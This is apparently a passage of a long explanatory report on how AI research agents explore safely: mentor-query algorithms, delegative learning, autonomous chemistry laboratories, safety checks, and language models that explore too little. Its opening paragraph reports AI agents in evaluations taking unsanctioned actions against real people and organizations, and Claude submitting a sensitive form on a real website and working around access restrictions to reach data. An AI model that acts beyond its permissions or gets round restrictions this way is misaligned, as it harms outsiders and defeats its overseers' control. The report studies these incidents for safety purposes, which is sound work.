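Fixing the configuration would not remove every such risk. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for 122 cybersecurity challenges, and the news outlet KRDO reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 runs. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier incidents, but still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders, but an agent built to search the live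 web must then practice on a substitute that may leave out what makes the real web difficult.

In the sealed-replica case, the trouble began when the model's assigned target shut down and it could no longer finish the exercise. Anthropic replayed that moment with one change to the instructions, which now let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns.

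## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that quits leaves its job unfinished. If someone can answer questions, the agent can instead ask what to do and carry on, but it has to decide when to ask. Asking at every step saves nobody any work, while an agent that asks too rarely may cause a catastrophe before it has learned enough to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that asks when it is in a state too far from those a mentor has already handled, and proved that it can ask less and less often.

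### How the agent decides

Suppose the chemistry agent must choose, for each reaction, between adding a reagent slowly and adding it all at once. Adding it all at once saves an hour but can overheat the flask. At each step the agent does the following:

1. A default learner, which takes no account of catastrophes, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar cases it has asked about before, keeps those in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the one closest to the present state.
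3. If the distance is at most a threshold ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the case to its record.

The second step is stricter than a general test of familiarity. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the learner proposes adding all the reagent at once. A past reaction only 0.05 away doesn't count if the chemist added the reagent slowly, because it isn't evidence that adding it all at once is safe. If the nearest reaction in which the chemist added it all at once is 0.3 away, the agent asks for help.

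The default learner can be a standard one that weights many candidate policies and cuts a policy's weight by about 63% when the mentor's choice contradicts it. The agent also asks at random times, including in familiar states, so that the learner keeps getting answers. The agent never needs to see a reward, and unlike the pessimistic agent, it doesn't compare its own prospects with the mentor's before asking.

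The method relies on Plaut and colleagues' assumption about similar states, which they call local generalization:

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × |*s* − *s*′|.

Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in state *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the mentor's action there. If *L* is 0.2 and two reactions are 0.1 apart, using the mentor's choice for one reaction in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points. Unlike SafeOpt, which needed a value for *L* before it could certify anything, this agent doesn't need one, because *L* affects only how strong the guarantee is. But it must measure distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one yet.

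### Why the risk shrinks

The theorem shows that as the number of steps *T* grows, the agent's average regret compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Both results hold even when some errors are irreparable.

For example, if we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one variable and a million steps sets its threshold at 0.001 and asks about 32,000 random questions, enough to limit the default learner to about 32 wrong choices. Each wrong choice that the agent acts on is within 0.001 of a case in which the mentor chose the same action, so it adds at most about 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, or about 3% for all 32. If a catastrophe wipes out all the reward, the expected loss is about 3% of the total.

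The added risk over a whole run of 100 million steps is only about 1%, even though the run is a hundred times longer. The agent knows the length in advance, so it sets a tighter threshold and asks roughly a million questions. That is a smaller share of the steps but many more questions in total.

Safe actions can still lead the agent into states where even the mentor would get little reward. Plaut and colleagues therefore apply local generalization to where actions lead as well as to immediate harm. They also count the reward the agent loses by reaching worse states than the mentor would have.

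The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, shows what happens without that condition. Suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but the agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and carries a 0.005% risk in the middle, so local generalization holds.

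An agent with a million steps and 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. It will choose wrongly on roughly 450,000 steps, each with an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 100% for the mentor. No single action is very dangerous, but the risks add up. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer.

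Chemists' decisions are usually less erratic than this. An agent can learn a rule like "add slowly above a certain concentration" from a few answers. The condition is less likely to hold near activity cliffs, where the right decision for one molecule may be a poor guide to the next. Simple rules also aren't enough by themselves, because without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the mentor's policy comes from a learnable family.

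### What each extra variable costs

The limits on regret and on the number of questions both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of variables that describe a state. Dividing by *T* gives the limit per step.

| Variables | 300 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Steps needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3% | 10,000 |
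| 5 | 62% | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 77% | 53% | 10²² |

With ten variables and a million steps, the theorem allows an agent to ask for help on about half the steps and lose about half of the mentor's reward. Halving these limits takes 16 times as many steps with one variable and about 4 million times as many with ten.

The exponent is so high because the agent has to collect answers throughout the space of possible states. If each variable's range is divided into tenths and the agent needs one answer for every combination, it needs 10 answers for one variable, 100,000 for five and 10 billion for ten. Ten variables is not many for a chemistry experiment, since temperature, time, pressure, stirring speed and three concentrations already make seven, before the agent has described the solvent or the catalyst. A warehouse robot may have as many variables, but it operates in a small part of the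 space, so the answers it gets early on remain useful. A research agent keeps moving to new combinations, where few of its old answers are close enough to help.

These figures are upper limits, and a real agent may do much better. They mainly reflect how slow learning is in many dimensions, rather than the added demands of safety. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound, for problems in which every mistake is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent. When mistakes are permanent, however, the agent also needs someone to answer its questions.

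An agent that starts with data may need to ask for help less often. Plaut and colleagues' agent knows nothing at first, and they expect that a set of past cases could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks. The chemistry agent has several thousand recorded reactions, which could replace many questions about ordinary reactions but would help least in areas where chemists have never worked.

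Another option is to describe the state with fewer variables. If ten measurements all depend on how fast a reaction releases heat and how fast the flask loses it, those two numbers may be enough, and the limit at a million steps falls from 53% to 10%. But to choose them, the agent has to know what makes the reaction dangerous, and in new chemistry that may be part of what it is trying to find out.

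### A mentor who is safe but rarely right

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can approach the best possible performance with a much weaker mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in each state.

The agent holds a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It draws one according to its probability and follows the best policy under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still holds. If so, the agent takes the action, since the advisor never does anything that leads into a trap. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and learns from what the advisor does. It also drops hypotheses that have become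 improbable, which lets it ask for help less often at a small risk of dropping the true one.

Suppose the laboratory has 20 safe catalysts. One yields 5 units a week, the others yield 1 each, and the advisor picks among them at random. The advisor would average 1.2 units a week, and an agent that always delegated would average the same. Kosoy's agent can use the advisor's choices to learn that all 20 are safe, then find the best one and keep using it, so its average approaches 5.

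For a horizon of a million steps, again ignoring constants, Kosoy's limit on regret is about 3% per step, with only about 32 delegations. It includes no penalty for dimension because the theorem covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses. But the ignored constants are large. The limit grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with ten hypotheses it already exceeds the most the agent could lose. MIRI, the research institute with which Kosoy was associated, acknowledges in its summary, *New paper* (2019), that these models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

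For research, the most important condition is that the advisor sometimes takes the best action. The probability of this can be tiny but not zero, and making it a thousand times smaller raises the limit on delegations about 180-fold. If the best catalyst is in a 21st bottle that the chemist would never open, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent will leave the bottle closed as long as it holds the true hypothesis about the chemist.

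Never destroying long-term value is also a demanding requirement, because an advisor has to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it. Suppose a storage tank is corroding, and each day of delay adds to the chance of a ruinous leak. An advisor who does nothing loses long-term value every day, so only one who already knows how to fix the tank qualifies. Kosoy concedes in the post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the requirement is still unrealistic for humans, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. A follow-up, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, introduces a version for dangers that the human operator can't handle alone. A research agent would need something like this if people wanted it to find a treatment for a disease that was already spreading.

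### Where no mentor has been

Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where a surgeon supervises surgical robots or a backup driver sits in an autonomous car. The surgeon has done the operation before, but a biologist at the research frontier would be supervising an agent on an experiment that nobody has done.

The algorithm doesn't account for this. When it asks about a truly new reaction, it records the chemist's answer the same way whether the chemist is certain or guessing, and later treats that answer as evidence about similar reactions, so a bad guess can cause errors on those too. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent only with the mentor. A mentor who avoids catastrophe on 99.99% of steps has a 63% chance of causing at least one in 10,000 steps, and an agent that did equally badly would have no regret.

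Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that their guarantee is only as good as the mentor. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". This is sensible for an autonomous weapon, but as a general rule for research it could forbid much of the work that people already do at acceptable risk. For example, the first chemist to make a compound has no mentor who has made it before, and society doesn't usually treat that as a reason to forbid the work.

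A mentor may still be able to judge safety without knowing the answer to the research question. A chemist who can't predict whether a catalyst will work may know that 5 milligrams of it behind a shield can't hurt anyone. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their design requires a mentor only to know *a* safe action, not to recognize every catastrophic one. Kosoy's condition is similar, but it also requires the advisor to try the promising option now and then. This is a good reply for most laboratory work.

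Asking for help is a weaker safeguard when the danger itself is new. Marie Curie knew as much about radium as anyone alive, yet she handled it for years with little protection because the harm took years to appear and nobody understood it yet. An agent that asked her how to store radium would have received a confident and dangerous answer. Mentors can also lose their competence when the agent changes the surroundings. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers must study how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe when they take over in situations that other policies have created. A chemist who works safely at a tidy bench may not know what to do halfway through a process that the agent designed.

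Several mentors could recognize more dangers than one, since a toxicologist, an explosives expert and a process engineer each know hazards that the others would miss. But Ebtekar and Cohen's agent may learn more slowly from a larger group, because one term in their limit on lost performance is 100 times larger with ten equally likely mentors than with one. The agent's performance is judged against the best mentor, but its safety depends on the most careless one, because the guarantee no longer covers an event once any mentor has caused it. If each of ten mentors has a 1% chance of being reckless, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of them is. A laboratory could avoid this by requiring the experts to agree before anyone runs an unprecedented experiment, though this would prevent some useful experiments.

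### Learning with nobody to ask

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who survives food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Liaw and Plaut (2025) developed a version of this idea in *Learning When Not to Learn*. At each step, their agent receives a case and can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or apply a policy it already has, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The policy works well in one fully familiar case, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that case.

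The agent sets a boundary at a distance of ln *T* from the familiar case, where *T* is the number of steps, and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the space into small boxes and applies its policy in each one until the results show that the policy does harm there. For a million steps, the boundary is at a distance of about 14, so if reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, no trial loses much more than 13. An agent that can earn up to 1 at each step can make up for a loss that large.

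Average regret again goes to zero for any fixed distribution of cases, but the guarantee takes effect slowly. At a million steps with one variable, the logarithms in the formula make the upper bound larger than the loss from always abstaining.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution can't help when every case is far from the familiar one. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, all at distance 1,000 from it. In one world the policy earns 1 everywhere, and in another its reward falls by 1 per unit of distance. An agent that tries the policy once loses 999 in the bad world, while one that never tries it forgoes 1,000 in the good world. As in Heaven or Hell, no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both worlds.

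That agent has to take the cases it receives, but a laboratory can often choose which cases to test. A trial at distance 0.5 would earn 1 in the good world and 0.5 in the bad one, so a few such trials could distinguish the two worlds without any loss. The agent could then work outward as SafeOpt does, subject to the same limits.

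## How autonomous laboratories choose untried experiments

An autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, combines automated equipment with software that uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery. Because these laboratories exist largely to try new things, their designers have had to decide how much caution to build in, and a few have measured its drawbacks.

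### Where caution enters the loop

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. The team gives the lab a target material that simulations predict to be stable or nearly stable. Software trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature. Robots mix and heat the powders, and other software identifies the product from X-ray measurements. If the target makes up less than half of the product, the lab tries other recipes until one succeeds or it runs out of options.

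Designers can add caution to this loop when they decide which materials and settings the laboratory may use, how it picks the next recipe, what it checks before the robots start, and how much evidence it needs before accepting a result.

The limits on the A-Lab's settings reduced the number of targets it made. It failed to make 17 of its 57 targets, 11 of them because a reaction was too slow. Chemists usually respond to a slow reaction by heating the powder for longer or at a higher temperature, or by regrinding it partway through, but the A-Lab's software could not choose any of these. When the researchers reground the failed products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed, which raised the success rate from 63% to 67%.

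The laboratory first tries recipes copied from those for similar known materials. These worked more often when the known material was very similar to the target, and they produced 30 of the 36 materials that the laboratory made. The other six came from recipes that the software designed after the first ones had failed, using what it had learned about which powders react with each other. A laboratory that only copied known recipes would have made a sixth fewer materials. About 70% of the 353 recipes did not produce their target, but the extra attempts did little harm because each failure used only some powder and furnace time.

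A limit on the number of experiments can also change how an agent explores. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for the best way to make a dye. Chemists prepared 28 small reactions with different oxidants, and the agent chose which to measure. In replays of the recorded data, an agent with a tight limit on measurements typically measured the best reaction on about its seventh try, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When the agent could measure all 28, it worked through them in sequence and reached the best one on its 21st try. The researchers ran that case only once, but it suggests that a tight limit can make an agent choose its measurements more carefully.

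### Learning which experiments will fail

Most autonomous laboratories that search for the best material or recipe use some form of Bayesian optimization, which normally needs a numerical result from every experiment. But a synthesis may produce none of the target material, or a film may peel off before anyone can measure it. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, list such failures among the main reasons to modify the standard method.

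*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this. Its software fits two models. One is trained on the successful experiments and predicts how good each untried candidate would be. The other is trained on all experiments, including failures, and estimates the chance that each candidate will work. This second model is given only whether an experiment worked, not how close it came to failing, so it has less information than SafeOpt, which measured the remaining safety margin.

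Suppose the chemistry agent has three candidates left. Promise combines the predicted result with a bonus for uncertainty.

| Candidate | Promise | Chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The simplest rule is to pick the most promising candidate whose chance of working is above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.2 selects A, 0.5 selects B, and 0.8 selects C.

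Another rule multiplies promise by the chance of working, but counts any chance above 0.5 as 0.5. A then scores 0.36, B 0.30 and C 0.15, so the agent picks A. Without the cap, it would pick B. The capped rule steers the agent away from likely failures without drawing it toward experiments that are almost certain to work.

A third rule becomes more cautious as failures accumulate. With the same cap, it scores each candidate as

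(1 − *c*ᵗ) × promise + *c*ᵗ × chance of working,

where *c* is the share of experiments that have failed so far and the designer sets *t*. At *t* = 1, if 30% have failed, A beats B by 0.75 to 0.57. If 80% have failed, B beats A by 0.52 to 0.50. Hickman and colleagues describe a higher *t* as more cautious, but because *c* is below 1, their formula makes it bolder.

They compared these rules with random choice and three "naive" strategies, which make no real use of the second model. One ignores failures, another assigns each failure the worst result seen so far, and the last assigns it the result the first model had predicted.

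The first tests used four mathematical functions, each with two continuous settings. Each of the 11 strategies ran 100 times on each function, with 100 experiments per run. Hickman and colleagues ranked the strategies by their total loss over a run. The rule with a threshold of 0.5 had an average rank of 4.4, compared with 6.6 for recording failures as the worst result. Recording the worst result kept failures to between 3% and 9% of experiments, but steered the search away from good settings close to ones that failed. The strategy that ignored failures kept proposing the same failed experiment, and up to 94% of its experiments failed.

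### Perovskites and kinase inhibitors

Two of the tests were more realistic and used data from earlier studies. In one, Hickman and colleagues used simulations of 1,276 possible perovskites, which are crystals that can turn sunlight into electricity. Only 111 were stable, and 7 of those also had the right electrical properties. Each strategy ran until it found one of the 7, and choosing an unstable crystal counted as a failure.

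The other test searched for a kinase inhibitor, in this case a drug that blocks an enzyme driving a type of leukemia. Of 270 possible molecules, chemists had tried to make 96 and succeeded with 71. A model predicted the outcomes for the other 174. About 21% of the full set counted as impossible to make, and each strategy searched for the most potent molecule among the rest.

The table converts the published average percentages into approximate numbers of experiments, with failures in brackets.

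| Strategy | Perovskites | Kinase inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 (156) | 136 (36) |
| Ignore failures | 114 (99) | 21 (7) |
| Record failures as worst result | 54 (43) | 32 (8) |
| Threshold 0.2 | 73 (61) | 22 (6) |
| Threshold 0.5 | 52 (39) | 29 (8) |
| Threshold 0.8 | 74 (58) | 44 (9) |

Hickman and colleagues conclude that rules with balanced risk do better on average than naive ones, though naive rules can do about as well when few experiments are bound to fail. The table partly supports this. Among the perovskites, where more than 90% of candidates fail, a search with a threshold of 0.5 found a good crystal in less than half as many experiments as one that ignored failures, and avoided about 60 failures. The paper says about 180 were avoided, but that figure appears to be based on both strategies testing all 1,276 candidates. Among the kinase inhibitors, ignoring failures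 was the fastest strategy.

But another naive strategy, recording failures as the worst result, did about as well as the 0.5 threshold in both tests. A laboratory with simple software could get most of the benefit from that one change.

The most cautious threshold had less encouraging results. Hickman and colleagues name it among the most effective strategies for the perovskites, but in their results it needed about 40% more experiments than the 0.5 threshold and had more failures. In the kinase test, 20% of its experiments failed, compared with 33% for the strategy that ignored failures. But it needed about twice as many experiments, so it had slightly more failures in total.

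Caution did reduce total failures in a harder version of the kinase test, where the goal was to find all 13 molecules with the best trade-offs between three targets. With the 0.8 threshold, about 24 of 209 experiments failed, compared with 42 of 137 when failures were ignored. The threshold avoided 18 failures but needed about 90 more successful experiments, so it was worthwhile only if a failure cost more than five times as much as a success. Recording failures as the worst result led to fewer failures and fewer experiments than the threshold, with about 20 failures in 146 experiments.

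All these comparisons count a failure as wasted effort. Hickman and colleagues explicitly assume that failures are inconvenient but not catastrophic, and distinguish their problem from safe Bayesian optimization, in which the agent must never cross the limit. They advise laboratories to choose a threshold based on how inconvenient a failure would be, and suggest about 0.8 for the worst cases, which might involve instrument repairs or even dangerous substances.

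An 80% chance of avoiding an accident is too low for experiments with dangerous substances. Over ten such experiments, the chance of at least one accident is 89%. The second model also needs data on failures before it can predict them, so some explosions would have to happen first. A laboratory therefore needs a separate safeguard for physical danger.

### When a failure could hurt someone

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares autonomous laboratories with self-driving cars and warns of accidents that range from near-misses to catastrophes. According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design, documented incidents include reactions that gave off more heat than the equipment could remove, robot collisions, and misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures. *PREVENT* (2025) points out that a mobile robot's usual sensors can miss a spill, a dropped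 vial or a contaminated glove on the floor, and that its lithium-ion battery can explode in a fire.

*Safe-SDL* proposes hard limits on temperature and pressure, on which chemicals may meet, on where robots may move, and on the order of steps. Software separate from the AI planner enforces them, so they hold even when the planner is wrong. One method, the control barrier function, restricts how fast the laboratory may approach a limit. If *h* is the remaining margin, the rule is

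rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 80 °C the margin is 20 degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 2 degrees a minute. At 95 °C it may rise by only 0.5 degrees a minute, and at 100 °C it may not rise at all. If the planner asks for faster heating, the software makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the rule. The agent can then run hot reactions and has to slow down only near the limit. The method works only if the software knows how its commands affect the temperature, which is hardest to know for a new reaction.

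The design also uses software to simulate each procedure before running it. In one example, the planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once, and the simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C. The software rejects the command, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes instead. The experiment takes half an hour longer, but the laboratory still gets a result that a ban on unfamiliar catalysts would have ruled out.

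*Safe-SDL* defines two measures that could show how many useful experiments such limits block: the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags and the share of intended experiments that it can safely run. It gives no values for either. It acknowledges that fixed limits restrict exploration, which is what the laboratory was built for, by confining it to conditions that someone has already studied. The paper calls for research on limits that expand with experience. SafeOpt already expands its limits this way for a single measured quantity, but a whole laboratory has many hazards and cannot measure all of them.

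In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured false positives in a simulated laboratory. Their system translates written safety rules, such as which chemicals not to mix, into checks that can block or change a robot's action. When a language model with no special training did the translation, 39.5% of outcomes were unsafe and 11.3% of interventions were false positives by the paper's measures. With the full system, these figures fell to 23.8% and 6.2%, and the robots finished more tasks. Better translation made the laboratory both safer and less restrictive, so some of the restriction that comes with caution is due to badly written checks.

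A second test had 70 dangerous scenarios and 30 safe ones. The system caught 41 of the dangerous ones. Even with perfect translations, it would have caught only 54, because the software had no type of check for the other 16, which included self-heating reactions. This gap is serious for research because a new reaction may well be dangerous in a way that nobody has written a check for.

Checks in real laboratories so far mostly concern the equipment. Software described in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) will not start an experiment if the robot has no vials or a technician has not finished setting it up. In Liu and colleagues' dye experiment, the software rejected or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests, mostly because the agent was repeating a request, trying to measure a reaction already in the queue or trying to use a busy instrument. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher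 lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 measurements.

These refusals barely affected the experiment, but none of the checks assessed whether the chemistry was dangerous, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also chose only what to measure, and people had already prepared every reaction. We therefore can't tell from the low refusal rate what a chemical safety check would block if the agent could choose the reactions too.

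### The A-Lab misreads some of its results

A laboratory can run a new experiment safely and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The A-Lab is the best-known case. Its *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts over 17 days. Chemistry World later covered a critique that concluded the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

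Critics questioned whether the materials were new and whether the A-Lab had identified them correctly. The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which records how a crystal scatters X-rays. An unfamiliar pattern might come from a new material or from a mixture of two different crystals, according to the Northwestern University magazine Helix. The software had no measured patterns for its targets, so it compared the products' patterns with ones calculated from simulations.

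The team published an *Author Correction* in January 2026. After rechecking the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other 4 inconclusive. They removed one more compound because the software's training data had included it. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

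After the correction, the A-Lab still made 36 of 57 targets without a ready-made recipe for any of them, which is a good result. But it had counted 40 successes and could not identify the 4 doubtful ones. A false success ends the search for a working recipe, because the A-Lab stops working on a target once it classifies it as made. The A-Lab also records which powders react with each other and skips recipes whose outcomes it predicts from that record. In some cases this removes up to 80% of the possible recipes, so one misread result could rule out a recipe that would have worked.

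Such mistakes become more common as a laboratory moves into unfamiliar territory, even if its instruments work equally well there. Suppose a test detects the target 95% of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when it is absent. If 70% of attempts succeed, as they might with familiar recipes, a positive result is right about 96% of the time. If only 5% succeed, it is right about 33% of the time, because there are many more failures to mistake for successes. Suppose a second test has the same error rates but uses a different physical principle, so that its errors are independent. If it is also positive, the chance that the target is present rises to 83%.

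*Safe-SDL* describes a laboratory where an AI-directed synthesis made the intended molecule together with a by-product of the same mass. The laboratory identified its products only by mass, so it treated the synthesis as successful, continued to the next steps, and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second test, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how the atoms in a molecule connect.

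An agent can also mistake a mechanical fault for a chemical result. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish the conditions that software orders, the conditions that the equipment produces, and what the instruments observe. If a robot fails to draw up a sample, the instrument detects no product, and a careless agent would conclude that the reaction doesn't work. Liu and colleagues' agent avoided this error by flagging two of the 28 reactions as possible failed transfers instead of ranking them as poor.

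Three chemists independently checked that agent's identification of the dye. The researchers then made a pure sample by a known method and confirmed that it gave the same signals. This is strong evidence, but the comparison was possible only because the dye was a known compound. A laboratory that makes something new has no reference sample. It can still run the experiment and be cautious about the conclusion, by repeating the synthesis or using a second kind of measurement before it builds on the result.

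### Cheap trials and open-ended chemistry

When trials are cheap and failures harmless, a laboratory can explore widely. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on an automated laboratory in which the language model GPT-5 designed the experiments. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, by mixing the cell's protein-making machinery with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The laboratory tested over 36,000 mixtures, about 100 times as many trials as the A-Lab ran in its 17 days, and cut the cost of the protein by 40%. A bad mixture spoiled only one tiny well on a plate, so the agent had little reason to avoid unfamiliar recipes. The task also had a clear score, the cost of a given amount of protein, and the mixtures were new mostly in the proportions of their ingredients.

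Exploratory chemistry often has no single score to maximize, because a reaction can give several possible products and the interesting one may be unexpected. For this kind of work, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, built a laboratory where mobile robots carry samples from a synthesis machine to two instruments, one that measures the masses of the molecules and one that uses NMR. The software gives each reaction a pass or a fail on each measurement, using criteria written by chemists. It uses both results, rather than yield, to decide which reactions to take further. It also repeats promising reactions to check that they work again.

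With this approach, the laboratory is cautious in interpreting results but free to try unfamiliar reactions. The second instrument and the repeats take some time, but they guard against the kind of error that ended some of the A-Lab's searches too early. The chemists still have to decide in advance what counts as a pass, so the laboratory may discard a valuable product if its signals don't meet their criteria.

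## Why language-model research agents explore too little

A laboratory gains little from letting its agent try unfamiliar reactions if the agent keeps proposing variations on its first idea. Many research agents now run on language models, and recent tests have found that these models often explore too little even when exploring is harmless.

An agent can fail to explore by stopping early or staying close to its first decent result. It can also explore badly, running many experiments but choosing uninformative ones or misreading the results. A bonus for trying new things might help an agent that stops early, but it would only give more data to an agent that misreads the data it already has.

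### Easy gains that lead nowhere

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three search problems, each with a mediocre answer that is easy to find and a much better one that is hard to find.

In the first, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has one narrow peak with a height of 20 and seven other hills no higher than 5. In the second, it explores a tree of 772 points. Some branches give good rewards immediately and then level off, while others start low and climb steadily. In the third, it sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular switches to all be right. Getting three right earns nothing, and the other 40 conditions give no clue about any of the four. A chemist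 faces the same problem when a reaction needs the right solvent, catalyst, temperature and additive together.

The models had 36 to 60 tries and were scored on their best result as a share of the maximum. JafariRaviz and colleagues compared them with programs a few lines long. For the curve, the program spreads 80% of its tries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point it has found. For the switches, it uses half its tries on random settings. With 24 random settings, it has about a 79% chance of getting all four crucial switches right in the same try at least once.

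All ten model setups scored below the simple program on every problem. The table shows the results for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, with 48 tries.

| Problem | GPT-5, one run | GPT-5, four runs of 12 tries | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Switches | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

These models mostly failed to explore. In one run on the curve, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, spread out its first six tries, then made the other 42 near hills it had already found. Extra tries helped the models much less than they helped the simple programs.

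One remedy, shown in the middle column of the table, is to divide the tries among separate runs that share nothing and keep the best result. This helps in practice because a new run is not committed to the old run's first idea, although a single well-planned run could in principle do at least as well with the same 48 tries. For example, if a run of 48 tries succeeds 20% of the time and the chance of success is proportional to the square root of the number of tries, a run of 12 succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of four such runs succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

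The other remedy is to periodically replace the model's record of its tries with a summary. With summaries, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.33 to as much as 0.62 on the curve and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the switches. The summaries contained no new data, but they included notes on unexplored gaps and a question about whether the search was stuck. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this advice rather than from a tidier record.

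GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests, and newer models are much stronger. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out by experimenting. The best current models can therefore explore well in games that give clear feedback.

### Looking around before starting work

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from success. They put agents in a simulated household, science laboratory or crafting game with no task to do, and gave them up to 100 steps to learn what they could about it. They scored the agents on coverage, the share of listed places, objects and possible actions that they discovered.

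Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, and a small open model, Qwen3-4B, covered 28.5%. Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for completing tasks. Its success rate rose from 23% to 74%, but its coverage fell to 18.8%. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B usually stopped within about 12 steps. The training had taught both models to finish tasks but gave no reward for exploration itself.

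Exploring more helps only if the agent explores well. In another test, each explorer wrote notes about the world, and the original Qwen3-4B used them to attempt tasks. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points with notes from Claude Opus 4.5 but fell by 2.2 points with its own. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to shallow, repetitive exploration, which fills the notes with incomplete or distracting information.

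One solution is to reward coverage in one of every six practice runs and task completion in the rest. With this mixed training, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore before each task. In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks repeated 63% of their actions and never recovered from an error, while agents given the mixed training repeated 25% and recovered about 20% of the time.

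These gains are modest but useful. However, the method requires a list of everything there is to find, which a laboratory looking for an unknown catalyst doesn't have.

### Enough data, but the wrong equations

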